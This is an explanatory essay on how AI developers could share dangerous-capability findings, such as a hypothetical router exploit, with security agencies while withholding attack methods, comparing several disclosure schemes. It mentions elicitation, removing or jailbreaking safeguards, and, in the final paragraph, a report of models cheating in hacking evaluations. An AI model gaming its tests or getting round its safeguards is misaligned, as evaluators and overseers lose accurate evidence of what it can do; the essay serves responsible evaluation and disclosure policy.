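# Sharing AI risk findings with security agencies while withholding attack methods

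## What a safety finding contains and why its method can be reused

Companies that build advanced AI models, the trained programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release. Testers want to know, among other things, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Government security agencies would want to know this too, but the evidence often doubles as instructions for causing the harm. For example, to show that a model can break into a computer, a tester gets it to break into one, which produces a record of how it was done.

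A safety finding consists of what a test established about a model, together with the evidence and method behind it. A developer can give an agency an aggregate capability judgment, which is a bare conclusion such as a risk level or a success rate. It can instead give a redacted report, which describes the test in full except for passages that would help an attacker. Or it can share the full technical detail, including prompts and code, so that the agency can repeat the result. Some of the agencies that collect warnings about cyberattacks also carry out cyberattacks, so how much a developer shares matters even if nothing leaks.

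### How testers arrive at a finding

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here usually something dangerous. For weapons, testers may compare how well people do at a task with the model and with an ordinary internet search. For hacking, a common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to get to a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer system. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes both methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

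The AI Security Institute has also built a larger exercise called "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, was the first to complete the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Such results are soon out of date, and by May 2026 the institute was reporting success rates near 100% for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in a separate set of narrower hacking tests.

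Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A model simply asked to find a flaw in a program may give a vague answer. The same model may find the flaw if it has carefully worded instructions, somewhere to run code, and surrounding software (a "scaffold") that feeds its errors back to it. The UK's AI Security Institute spends a few days on quick automated checks and several weeks on its most thorough tests, but it wrote that it was still a long way from claiming to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the test didn't bring out what it can do. Scores can also be too high if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they use for scoring.

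Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Training can make a model refuse to write a computer virus, and a filter can block questions about nerve agents. Access rules limit who can use the model. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to around 40 organizations because of its offensive abilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Since safeguards can hide an ability from testers as well as criminals, UK AISI asks developers for a version of the model without them, and lists breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods. A good tester therefore knows some ways to get past the safeguards on a model that the public can use.

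A vulnerability is a flaw in software that can be attacked, and an exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses the flaw to attack the software. If a login page lets in anyone who types a name of more than a thousand letters, that flaw is the vulnerability, and a script that sends such a name and opens a session is the exploit. People confuse the two, which can greatly change how a finding sounds. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An anonymous official in the same Associated Press story said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Someone who had heard only the senator's statement would not know that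 the model may only have identified vulnerabilities in those hours.

### One finding in five layers

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can take over a common type of office router, the box that connects a company's computers to the internet. This example and its numbers are invented. The developer's knowledge falls into five layers, from the most general to the most specific.

| Layer | What it holds in the router case |
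|---|---|
| Judgment | The model can take full control of this type of router without human help. The developer rates the risk as high. |
| Measured numbers | It succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts. The previous model failed in all 20. |
| Conditions and effort | Safeguards off. The model had a copy of the router's built-in software but no design documents. Each attempt cost $3,000 in computing, after two researchers had spent three weeks on elicitation. |
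| Method | The prompts, the scaffold, the data for further training, and the order in which the model searched for a flaw and turned it into an attack. |
| Working artifact | The exploit: a program that gives whoever runs it control of any router of this type that still has the flaw. |

A defender learns from the judgment where to look. Without knowing what the flaw is, a government department can count how many of these routers it owns, move its most sensitive traffic off them and press the manufacturer for a review, but it cannot repair anything. An attacker learns that searching this router will turn up a flaw, which is of little use to a person with no comparable model but more useful to a foreign intelligence service that has one. If the developer says only that its model can compromise "network equipment", defenders and attackers both learn less.

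Defenders can use the numbers to rank this threat against others and see how fast it is growing. Even a 35% success rate gives an attacker who tries five times about an 88% chance (1 − 0.65⁵) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. An attacker could use the same calculation to set a budget, but it wouldn't help them carry out the attack.

Without the conditions, that 35% is hard to interpret. Success with safeguards off and after weeks of expert preparation shows what a state could do if it stole or built such a model, but it is little evidence of what a customer with an ordinary account could do. A defender can use this layer to work out whom to worry about, while an attacker learns how much effort the attack takes and gets a useful hint that the built-in software is enough to work from. UK AISI's results for "The Last Ones" are a published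 example of the second and third layers. They include the steps completed, the number of attempts and the amount of text each model processed.

With the method, meaning the prompts and the scaffold, an agency can repeat the test to check the finding, try it on other models, and look for flaws in other equipment before someone else finds them. An attacker with the method can do the same. The method also remains useful after the flaw is fixed. Once the manufacturer has repaired the router, the exploit no longer works on machines whose owners have installed the repair, but the same prompts and scaffold may work on another brand of router or on a firewall. If they include a way around the model's safeguards, they also work for anyone with access to the model until the developer blocks it.

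UK AISI treats knowledge of how to elicit harmful abilities and remove safeguards as extremely sensitive. It limits access to named staff and warns that evaluators' work might produce AI systems riskier than the ones they started with. It wants the companies whose models it tests to trust its results, without revealing its full testing methodology even to them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry proposal for matching detail to audience, acknowledges that experts in biology also disagree about how openly to report elicitation.

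The manufacturer can repair the flaw fastest if it has the exploit, because its engineers can watch the fault happen and confirm that their fix stops it. A network owner can run the exploit against its own routers to learn what an attack looks like in the logs. The exploit also removes nearly all the work for an attacker. Someone who could never have found the flaw, and who has no access to the model, can now break into office networks. A capable state service might save a few weeks, while a petty criminal can carry out an attack that was out of reach before.

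### Hazards from ideas and hazards from data

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a suitably prepared developer needs. Sometimes, showing that something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it and succeed.

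In the router case, the prompts and the exploit are data hazards, and the judgment is an idea hazard. A developer that withholds the two lowest layers removes most of the data hazard but does not reduce the idea hazard. Bostrom also described an attention hazard, in which public information becomes more dangerous because someone points to it. An attacker has many possible targets, and a warning that names one type of router shortens the search.

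The paper also describes harms from withholding information. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may conclude that it is valuable and try harder to find it, so three blacked-out pages in a report on a named router could suggest where to look. Bostrom also observed that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. AI developers are open to the same suspicion because they have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, whether or not security requires it. The paper does not estimate how common or serious any of these hazards are, so a developer can use it to identify hazards but not to decide how much detail to withhold.

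### Why the receiver matters

Three government bodies come up repeatedly in this subject.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models and is the industry's main contact in the US government. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and it coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The unit adopted that new name as the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), but its news items still use CAISI.

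The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects government systems and spies on foreign ones. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* adds a third task, enabling computer network operations, and describes the agency as a combat support agency within the US Department of War. The NSA's recruitment page, *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, lists "combined defense and offense operations" under the heading of cybersecurity.

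The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the British science ministry. The institute says that it tests models before release and tells the British and allied governments what it finds, and that its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), the ministerial statement that gave the institute its present name, committed it to working with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the national security community.

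Both civilian testers have links to the security agencies. CAISI convenes a taskforce on AI and national security that includes the NSA and, according to NIST, had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. Evaluators from across government may also take part in CAISI's tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Taskforce membership does not show that any particular exploit has passed from one agency to another, but a developer who gives CAISI the full technical detail should not assume that only CAISI will read it.

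Suppose the router exploit reaches the NSA as a warning. The agency could protect American government routers and tell the manufacturer. It could instead say nothing to the manufacturer and use the exploit against a foreign ministry that bought the same router. These options conflict because the manufacturer's repair would also reach the foreign ministry and stop the exploit from working there. The developer who sent the warning may never learn which option the agency chose.

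Some evidence suggests that an agency with offensive and defensive missions will use one AI system for both. In April 2026, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos, though it was unclear how, and that other organizations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for flaws. In June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers had been placed at the agency to adapt it. That same month, Finley described defensive work with the same model, a search for flaws in classified American systems. These reports make reuse plausible, but none of them concerns a safety finding or shows that the NSA has turned a developer's warning into a weapon.

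People also dispute whether such reuse would be a harm. Bostrom set aside cases in which information lets someone do justified harm, as when the police learn where a criminal is hiding. A person who approves of American operations against Iranian networks might count the router exploit as such a case. But even that person has a reason to limit copies, because in Bostrom's account of military research, one side produces the knowledge, the other side gets it through spies or leaks, and the first side ends up facing its own inventions.

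So a developer has good reason to prefer sharing the upper layers, if it can do so without revealing the lower ones. But the upper layers may not be enough for an agency to judge the threat. An agency that has the judgment, the numbers and the conditions for the router knows that one type of device is exposed to a well-equipped attacker. It still can't tell whether the developer ran the test properly, whether the same attack would work on the agency's own routers with their different settings, or what its network staff should look for now.

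## Published rules for matching detail to audience

Several groups have published rules for deciding who should see which parts of a safety finding. An industry association wrote one set for biology tests, and a Canadian government institute wrote another for evaluators in general. Researchers have proposed rules for warning the American government and for exchanges between national AI institutes. None of these rules binds developers. They mostly aim to keep dangerous detail from criminals, foreign rivals and competitors, and with some exceptions they treat governments as trusted readers.

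### Three tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) has the longest list of items. The Forum, an association of AI developers, drew the list from expert discussions about tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Its *Publications* page listed no counterpart for hacking tests as of July 2026, so a developer with a finding like the router one would have to adapt the biology tiers.

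The first tier, for the public, contains the research question, the general field, the type of test, the expertise of any human participants, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main results and the study's limitations. Developers should also publish sample tasks with anything hazardous removed, so a question about a virus might appear without the virus's name. If the test itself is already public, they should publish its method and results in full.

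The second tier is for trusted networks, which include relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers. Readers in this tier can see in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, elicitation techniques (which the Frontier Model Forum calls "model enhancements"), and fully specified threat models, which are complete accounts of how someone could cause the harm. For the gravest threats, though, the Forum would keep even the threat models mostly private. Member firms also have their own channel for exchanging news of vulnerabilities and threats, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*.

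The third tier, private disclosure, covers specific model vulnerabilities, private test datasets, and the data that developers used to make a model better at a biology test. In the Forum's view, the risks of sharing these even with trusted networks outweigh the benefits. Besides the developer, the company that deploys the model, the evaluator and "relevant national security groups" can be told of a model vulnerability if it bears on a decision they have to make. More people may learn of it once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

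Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk because their tier depends on the result. Developers would normally name the model they tested, but naming one that readily produces harmful information and has weak safeguards would tell attackers which model to use. If that model is already public, the Forum would still name it, since outside security experts can then help. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level. When researchers claim a model lacks an ability, some experts want them to publish more than usual, because there is less to misuse and outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a developer followed both pieces of advice, readers could take a sudden lack of detail as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold.

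The Forum recorded a disagreement over elicitation. Many experts argue that developers should publish their techniques, and the Forum accepts that these help others interpret and reproduce a score. But publication could also draw attention to dangerous abilities and help malicious users bring them out, and the experts did not agree widely enough to put elicitation in the public tier. As a compromise, developers might publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as giving the model tools. For the router, the public could learn that two researchers spent three weeks on elicitation, but not what they did.

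*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It lists some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them", could be sensitive to share. This distinction is hard to apply to a hacking test. The testers in the router case measured the model's ability by getting as much out of it as they could, so testing and elicitation were largely the same work.

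### What a reader could work out

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible and withhold specific information for specific reasons. (The institute is also abbreviated CAISI, but it is separate from the American unit.) Under the Forum's tiers, by contrast, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. In a doubtful case, a developer following the Forum would hold back, while one following the Canadian guidance would lean toward publishing.

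At a minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the result's limits and any conflicts of interest. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also wants almost every result to include a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. A model that gets 83 questions right out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The same calculation for the router, where the model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, gives about 18% to 57%. An agency that heard only "35%" might plan for a threat much smaller or larger than the evidence allows. Developers have little reason to leave the interval out, since it helps defenders and is almost useless to attackers.

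The institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the result with little risk of misuse. Trusted actors, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may see more sensitive material under appropriate controls. Developers or owners of the AI system may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve it.

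For tests of misuse, the Canadian AI Safety Institute also says that evaluators should analyze what a recipient could infer from any information before sharing it. This is stricter than searching a report for dangerous passages. A report on the router could omit every prompt and still mention that the model worked from the built-in software, needed no design documents and spent most of its time on the login page. A skilled reader could combine these details into a search plan. For public reports, the institute advises evaluators to withhold every feature of the test that could help malicious users, and to offer a general description that gives no clue to the prompts. Its advice on dangerous findings is therefore close to the Forum's, although its default is more open.

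The check depends on the reader, because an intelligence service with its own advanced model will infer more from the same page than a hobbyist will. The institute offers no procedure for estimating what a given reader already knows, so evaluators have to guess, and they may know least about intelligence services and other highly capable readers.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute also suggests holding back part of every test, and probably a large part, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Those models then score well because they were trained on the answers. An agency that gets only sample questions should therefore not assume that the rest is dangerous, since it may have been withheld to keep the test valid.

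The Canadian post is one of a series from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share as a question the network still had open in early 2026. By July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) described the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency", with selective disclosure for weapons data and ways around safeguards.

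That same month the network completed its first guidance on good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators record each change they make to a prompt, why they made it and what effect it had. It also recommends recording whether safeguards were on, any methods used to get around them and how well those methods worked. The guidance mainly concerns simpler tests than simulated attacks on a computer network, but many of its practices also apply to those simulations. An evaluator who followed it would have a full written account of the elicitation. If the test concerned misuse, an evaluator who also followed the Canadian post would withhold much of that account from the public.

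### A clearing house for warnings

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get findings to the American government quickly. It draws on 66 expert interviews and on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the computer security practice of first telling the party that can fix a flaw, then telling others after a fix or a deadline. In this proposal, the flaw is an ability of an AI model that someone could use for serious harm.

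The proposal has three roles. Finders, who discover the ability, may be developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. A coordinator, preferably a government office, collects their reports, sorts them by urgency and passes the important ones to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies and others who can reduce the harm, such as firms that make DNA to order. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. The public is told last, to give defenders as much time as possible before others learn that the ability exists.

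A report would identify the developer and the model, state how sensitive the information is, and fully describe the dangerous-capability tests and their results. It would also cover the scale of the testing, the measures the developer has taken or planned, and the computing power used for training. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture (its internal design), the training data, and the techniques for training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). They reasoned that this information is commercially sensitive and that thieves could use it to build competing systems. Companies that fear leaks may also choose not to report.

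The exclusions therefore protect the developer's business, and any limit on what an agency could reuse is a side effect. They also leave it unclear whether the router's method should be shared, because prompts and scaffolds are on neither list. A "full accounting" of the tests might include them, but elsewhere O'Brien and colleagues advise agencies not to gather "any insights about how to achieve given capabilities". A developer could cite these passages to justify either sharing or withholding the prompts.

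People who want outsiders to run tests, rather than only read about them, favor sharing more information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for four kinds of information, including training data and safety measures. A company that puts accuracy first might even share its scaffold designs, although the paper warns that attackers could exploit them if they leaked. A team trying to measure a model's full ability may need the training data, which an office that sorts warnings can do without.

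O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a hypothetical case similar to the router example. A developer finds during training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. CISA checks the result using the government's own testing capacity and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then work with the developer, using the model to find flaws so that others can repair them. Because the government tests the warning itself, the first report need not contain the attack method. This works only if the government has the staff and access to run such tests.

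Developers' own promises are much vaguer. In the safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind "aims" to tell government authorities if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. The company "may" include the test design, the results and its plans for reducing the risk. The review gave it half marks on this point because the wording was loose.

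### Sharing between national institutes

Findings that a developer shares with one recipient may later reach others. By 2025, several developers were already giving national AI institutes many details of their tests, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that the institutes would want to share datasets of potentially dangerous model answers with each other and would have to build secure systems to do so.

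Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed rules for this second step. An institute would first ask whether the information is proprietary, then whether a leak could advance sensitive research or make attacks easier. Thurnherr calls testing standards, testing software and definitions of an incident "no brainers" to share. The British and American institutes should not, by default, give the whole network "high trust" information, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and test results for unreleased models, but they might share it with a particular ally.

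Detailed test methods, including ways of eliciting dangerous abilities, fall into a "gray area" between the two. More institutes could run tests if they had these methods, but a leak would help malicious users elicit the same abilities. Thurnherr also puts risk estimates in the gray area, because learning that a model is dangerous could give someone a motive to break in and use it. Test results from before a model's release move from "high trust" to the gray area once the model is out, when disclosing them is less likely to damage a company's commercial position or its trust in the institute.

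### The router finding under four schemes

The table classifies the router finding under each scheme, assuming the developer has not yet released the model. Some entries are extrapolations, because the Forum wrote about biology and none of the four schemes lists a software exploit.

| Layer | Frontier Model Forum | Canadian AI Safety Institute | O'Brien and colleagues | Thurnherr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
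| Judgment | Public as a risk level, without the router's type | Public, unless it points to the attack | Coordinator and defenders first | Particular allies at most |
| Measured numbers | Public or trusted networks | Public, with confidence interval | Coordinator and defenders first | Particular allies at most |
| Conditions and effort | Hours and general approach public | Public if readers cannot infer the attack | In the report | Case by case |
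| Method | Trusted networks, but training data private | Trusted actors and the AI developer | Fine-tuning left out, prompts unclear | Case by case |
| Working artifact | Private | Trusted actors and the AI developer | Not listed | Not listed |

The schemes disagree even about who should be told that a model is dangerous. The Forum and the Canadian institute would usually tell the public. O'Brien and colleagues would wait until defenders have had time to act, and Thurnherr would not tell the full network of friendly institutes before the model's release. The schemes differ partly because they have different purposes. The first two are meant to make published test results credible, so the public has to hear the results. The other two are about warnings, which lose value if attackers hear them at the same time as defenders.

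The published rules also differ on who should receive the attack method. The Forum's tiers could allow it to go to rival AI companies and suppliers as well as to agencies. The Canadian institute would send ways around safeguards only to parties with an established role in making AI safer. O'Brien and colleagues would have the government decline to receive at least part of the method.

Neither the Forum's scheme nor the Canadian institute's covers giving the exploit to the router's manufacturer, which would make the repair in the router case. Both schemes deal with flaws in AI models, which the Forum and the institute expect the AI developer to repair. The manufacturer fits O'Brien and colleagues' broad class of defenders, but they don't say whether it would get the exploit.

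### When the receiver could be an attacker

These schemes mostly treat leaks as the danger in telling a government, which would mean giving the most detail to the agencies with the best security. But good security doesn't stop an agency from using the method itself. A signals intelligence service, for example, is likely to be good at both keeping an exploit secret and using it.

Sorting readers by security clearance has the same weakness. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested giving each organization a level of detail that fits its clearance and legal mandate. A clearance is evidence that someone can keep a secret, but not of what their agency will do with it. The legal mandate is a better guide, except for the NSA, which has a double mission. The Forum's condition that the information should bear on a decision doesn't help either, because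 an exploit bears on decisions to attack as well as to defend.

Two of the schemes contain the beginnings of a stricter rule. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would send ways around safeguards to bodies with an established role in improving AI safety "in the public interest". CAISI and UK AISI would qualify, while an agency that also carries out attacks would have a weaker claim. O'Brien and colleagues left the NSA off their tentative list for the working group on hacking, which CISA would lead. They also suggested written agreements under which agencies would use a report only for stated purposes, "to the extent this is legally feasible". They proposed that the United States give other countries a credible signal that it will not turn a reported ability into a weapon, but as diplomacy rather than as a condition a developer could attach to a report.

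A developer that took the possibility seriously would treat the exploit and the method differently. It could give the exploit to the router's manufacturer at once and to the agency only when a repair is ready, when the exploit would be much less useful for attack. The drawback is that the government's own network staff would have to wait to learn what the attack looks like. No date is safe for sharing the method, because it remains useful after any one flaw is repaired. The Forum's rule that news of a vulnerability can spread after a fix, or after 12 months, therefore suits a single flaw but not the prompts and the scaffold.

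There is also a good case for trusting the agencies. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the government should not depend entirely on what companies tell it, and that officials have knowledge that companies lack, such as classified information about weapons. A government can order tests of similar models, press suppliers to tighten their checks and warn its allies. It can also be removed by voters, who have no such power over the managers of an AI company. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is already breaking into this type of router. The developer would have no way of knowing this, and waiting for the manufacturer would leave American offices exposed to the attack.

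The evidence for distrust is fairly thin. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that experts and policymakers at a closed meeting in Ottawa feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The speakers were anonymous, and their general doubt about American policy does not show that an agency has misused a safety finding. Still, a developer cannot take back an exploit after sharing it, so it has reason to be careful even without proof of misuse.

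The arguments for trust support giving the details to someone in government, but not necessarily to an agency that conducts attacks. A developer could get much of the same benefit by giving them to CISA or CAISI. This protects the method only if the office can keep it from other agencies, and CAISI already works with the NSA. None of the four schemes explains how a civilian office would refuse a request from an intelligence agency.

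## Aggregate capability judgments and what an agency can decide from them

If a civilian office might have to hand an attack method to an intelligence agency, a developer can protect the method by withholding it from the office and sharing only an aggregate capability judgment, such as a risk level or a success rate. Such a judgment contains no prompts or code that someone could run against a foreign ministry's routers. The agency must still decide how to respond to the threat, and how much the judgment helps depends on its form and on what the developer discloses about the testing behind it.

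### Forms of judgment and the decisions they support

The least detailed judgment is whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was identifying abilities that could lead to severe harm, and it wanted to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. When an agency and a developer share such a definition, they can respond to news of a crossing with steps they have already planned, such as warning network operators or asking for early access to the model. But the agency cannot tell how far above or below the threshold a model is. If the developer has not shared the definition, the agency can do little except ask for more information.

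A risk level such as "high" usually combines the model's ability with the strength of its safeguards and the kinds of people who might misuse it. An agency with a small staff can use risk levels to decide which warning to look into first, at least when the levels come from the same developer. But "high" for the router model could mean that the attack is easy, or that the developer is about to release the model with weak safeguards. The agency would protect its routers in the first case and press for a delay in the second, but it can't tell which case it faces from the risk level alone.

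A success rate is more useful, especially with a comparison. In the router case, the new model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and the previous model in none of 20. If the two models were equally good, all seven successes would come from the new one only about 0.4% of the time. The agency can therefore treat the improvement as real and give routers higher priority. It cannot estimate how many offices attackers will break into, because that also depends on how many attackers have such a model and how well the offices protect their networks.

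Other judgments compare the model with people. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. If a model can do expert tasks, an agency should plan for attackers who lack that experience. But the agency can't conclude that a beginner with the model would succeed against a real network, because the test measured the model working on its own in an artificial setting.

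These comparisons are easy to misread. UK AISI found that the best models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%, so a model 60% better would score about 61%. In another test, people without a scientific background who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures. If 20 in 100 people had succeeded with the internet alone (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 in 100, which is less than three times as many.

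A judgment can also include the average cost of a success. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure proposed by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities: the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For the router, 20 attempts at $3,000 each produced 7 successes, or about $8,600 per success. The agency can conclude that a criminal gang could afford this, and that it should warn offices beyond its most sensitive ones. But $8,600 isn't the full cost of an attack, because it excludes the three weeks two researchers spent on elicitation. An attacker without their method would have to do similar work first.

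### What repeated attempts show

Suppose that the new model had failed in all 20 attempts on the router. An official might take this to mean that the model can't do it. But if the model's true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

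The 20 failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14%. At that rate, an attacker has a better-than-even chance of getting in within five attempts. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the developer would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $900,000 at the router's $3,000 per attempt. UK AISI generally made 10 attempts at each task for the Trends Report, and 10 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

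Low success rates can also look safer than they are. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An attacker usually needs only one success. In UK AISI's hacking tests with large computing budgets, an attempt cost about $10 on average, so 50 attempts would cost about $500. An agency that heard "the model usually fails" might give the warning low priority, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed for hundreds of dollars.

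The second calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. A model that scores 5% on a set of 100 tasks might have a 5% chance at each one, in which case 50 attempts would probably be enough to solve any given task. Or it might always solve five of the tasks and never solve the other 95, so more attempts wouldn't solve any more tasks. The developer can tell the agency which case applies without revealing how the model solved anything.

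Testers also count successes in different ways. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that OpenAI credits a model with completing a simulated network attack if any of 16 attempts works. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass such a test 56% of the time. An agency that compared this 56% with another developer's 5% per-attempt success rate would see a large gap between two equally capable models.

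### How effort changes a score

Models process text in small units called tokens, and testers usually cap the tokens per attempt to keep costs down. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it across a danger threshold. In the institute's hacking tests, success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

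Larger token budgets raise scores more for newer models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that would take about 14 hours, at the same reliability. No model completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the success rate is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound. On a set of health questions, though, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works.

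The scaffold also affects the score. UK AISI spent two weeks improving one and raised a leading model's score on its hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. A foreign service that worked on the same model for a year might get considerably more out of it than a developer that tested it for three weeks before release.

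Even the highest achievable score on a test may be unclear. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws permit the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that exploited 292 of the flaws would have a raw score of 33%, but on Epoch AI's assumption it would have exploited about half of those that permit the attack.

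### Effort figures that leave out the method

A developer can report most of this effort without revealing the prompts or the scaffold. UK AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time, so readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also wants evaluators to make clear whether a score reflects one attempt or hundreds of differently worded requests, as a determined criminal might make. The table applies this advice to the router, with a few invented details.

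| Effort figure | Router case | What the agency can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20, with none left out | How uncertain the success rate is |
| Staff time | Two researchers for three weeks | Whether a small group could match the effort |
| Money | $3,000 per attempt, $60,000 in all | Which attackers could afford it |
| Limits | 50 million tokens per attempt, with success still rising at the limit | Whether the score is a lower bound |
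| Tools allowed | Running code, but no internet search | Whether a real attacker would have more help |
| Expert help | Specialists prepared the test but gave no hints during it | Whether a beginner could get the same result |
| Model tested | Final version, safeguards off | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |

An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts, but a list of tools could suggest how the attack works. If the exact list would reveal too much, a developer could write "standard programming tools" instead.

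UK AISI published effort figures of this kind for jailbreaks, a different sort of attack that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across a range of requests about misusing biology. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. An agency can see from these figures that the second model's safeguards would stop more people, and can press other developers to match them, without learning how to carry out either jailbreak. The figures describe skilled testers attacking one heavily defended category, so they are a poor guide to how long a beginner would take or how well the same models resist requests for help with hacking.

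### Why "cannot" needs more support than "can"

A developer needs only one genuine success to show that a model can take over a router, even if later attempts fail. An agency can act on that warning even if it knows little about the test. But an apparent success may not be genuine. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a developer should say whether someone checked that the model really did what the test was meant to measure.

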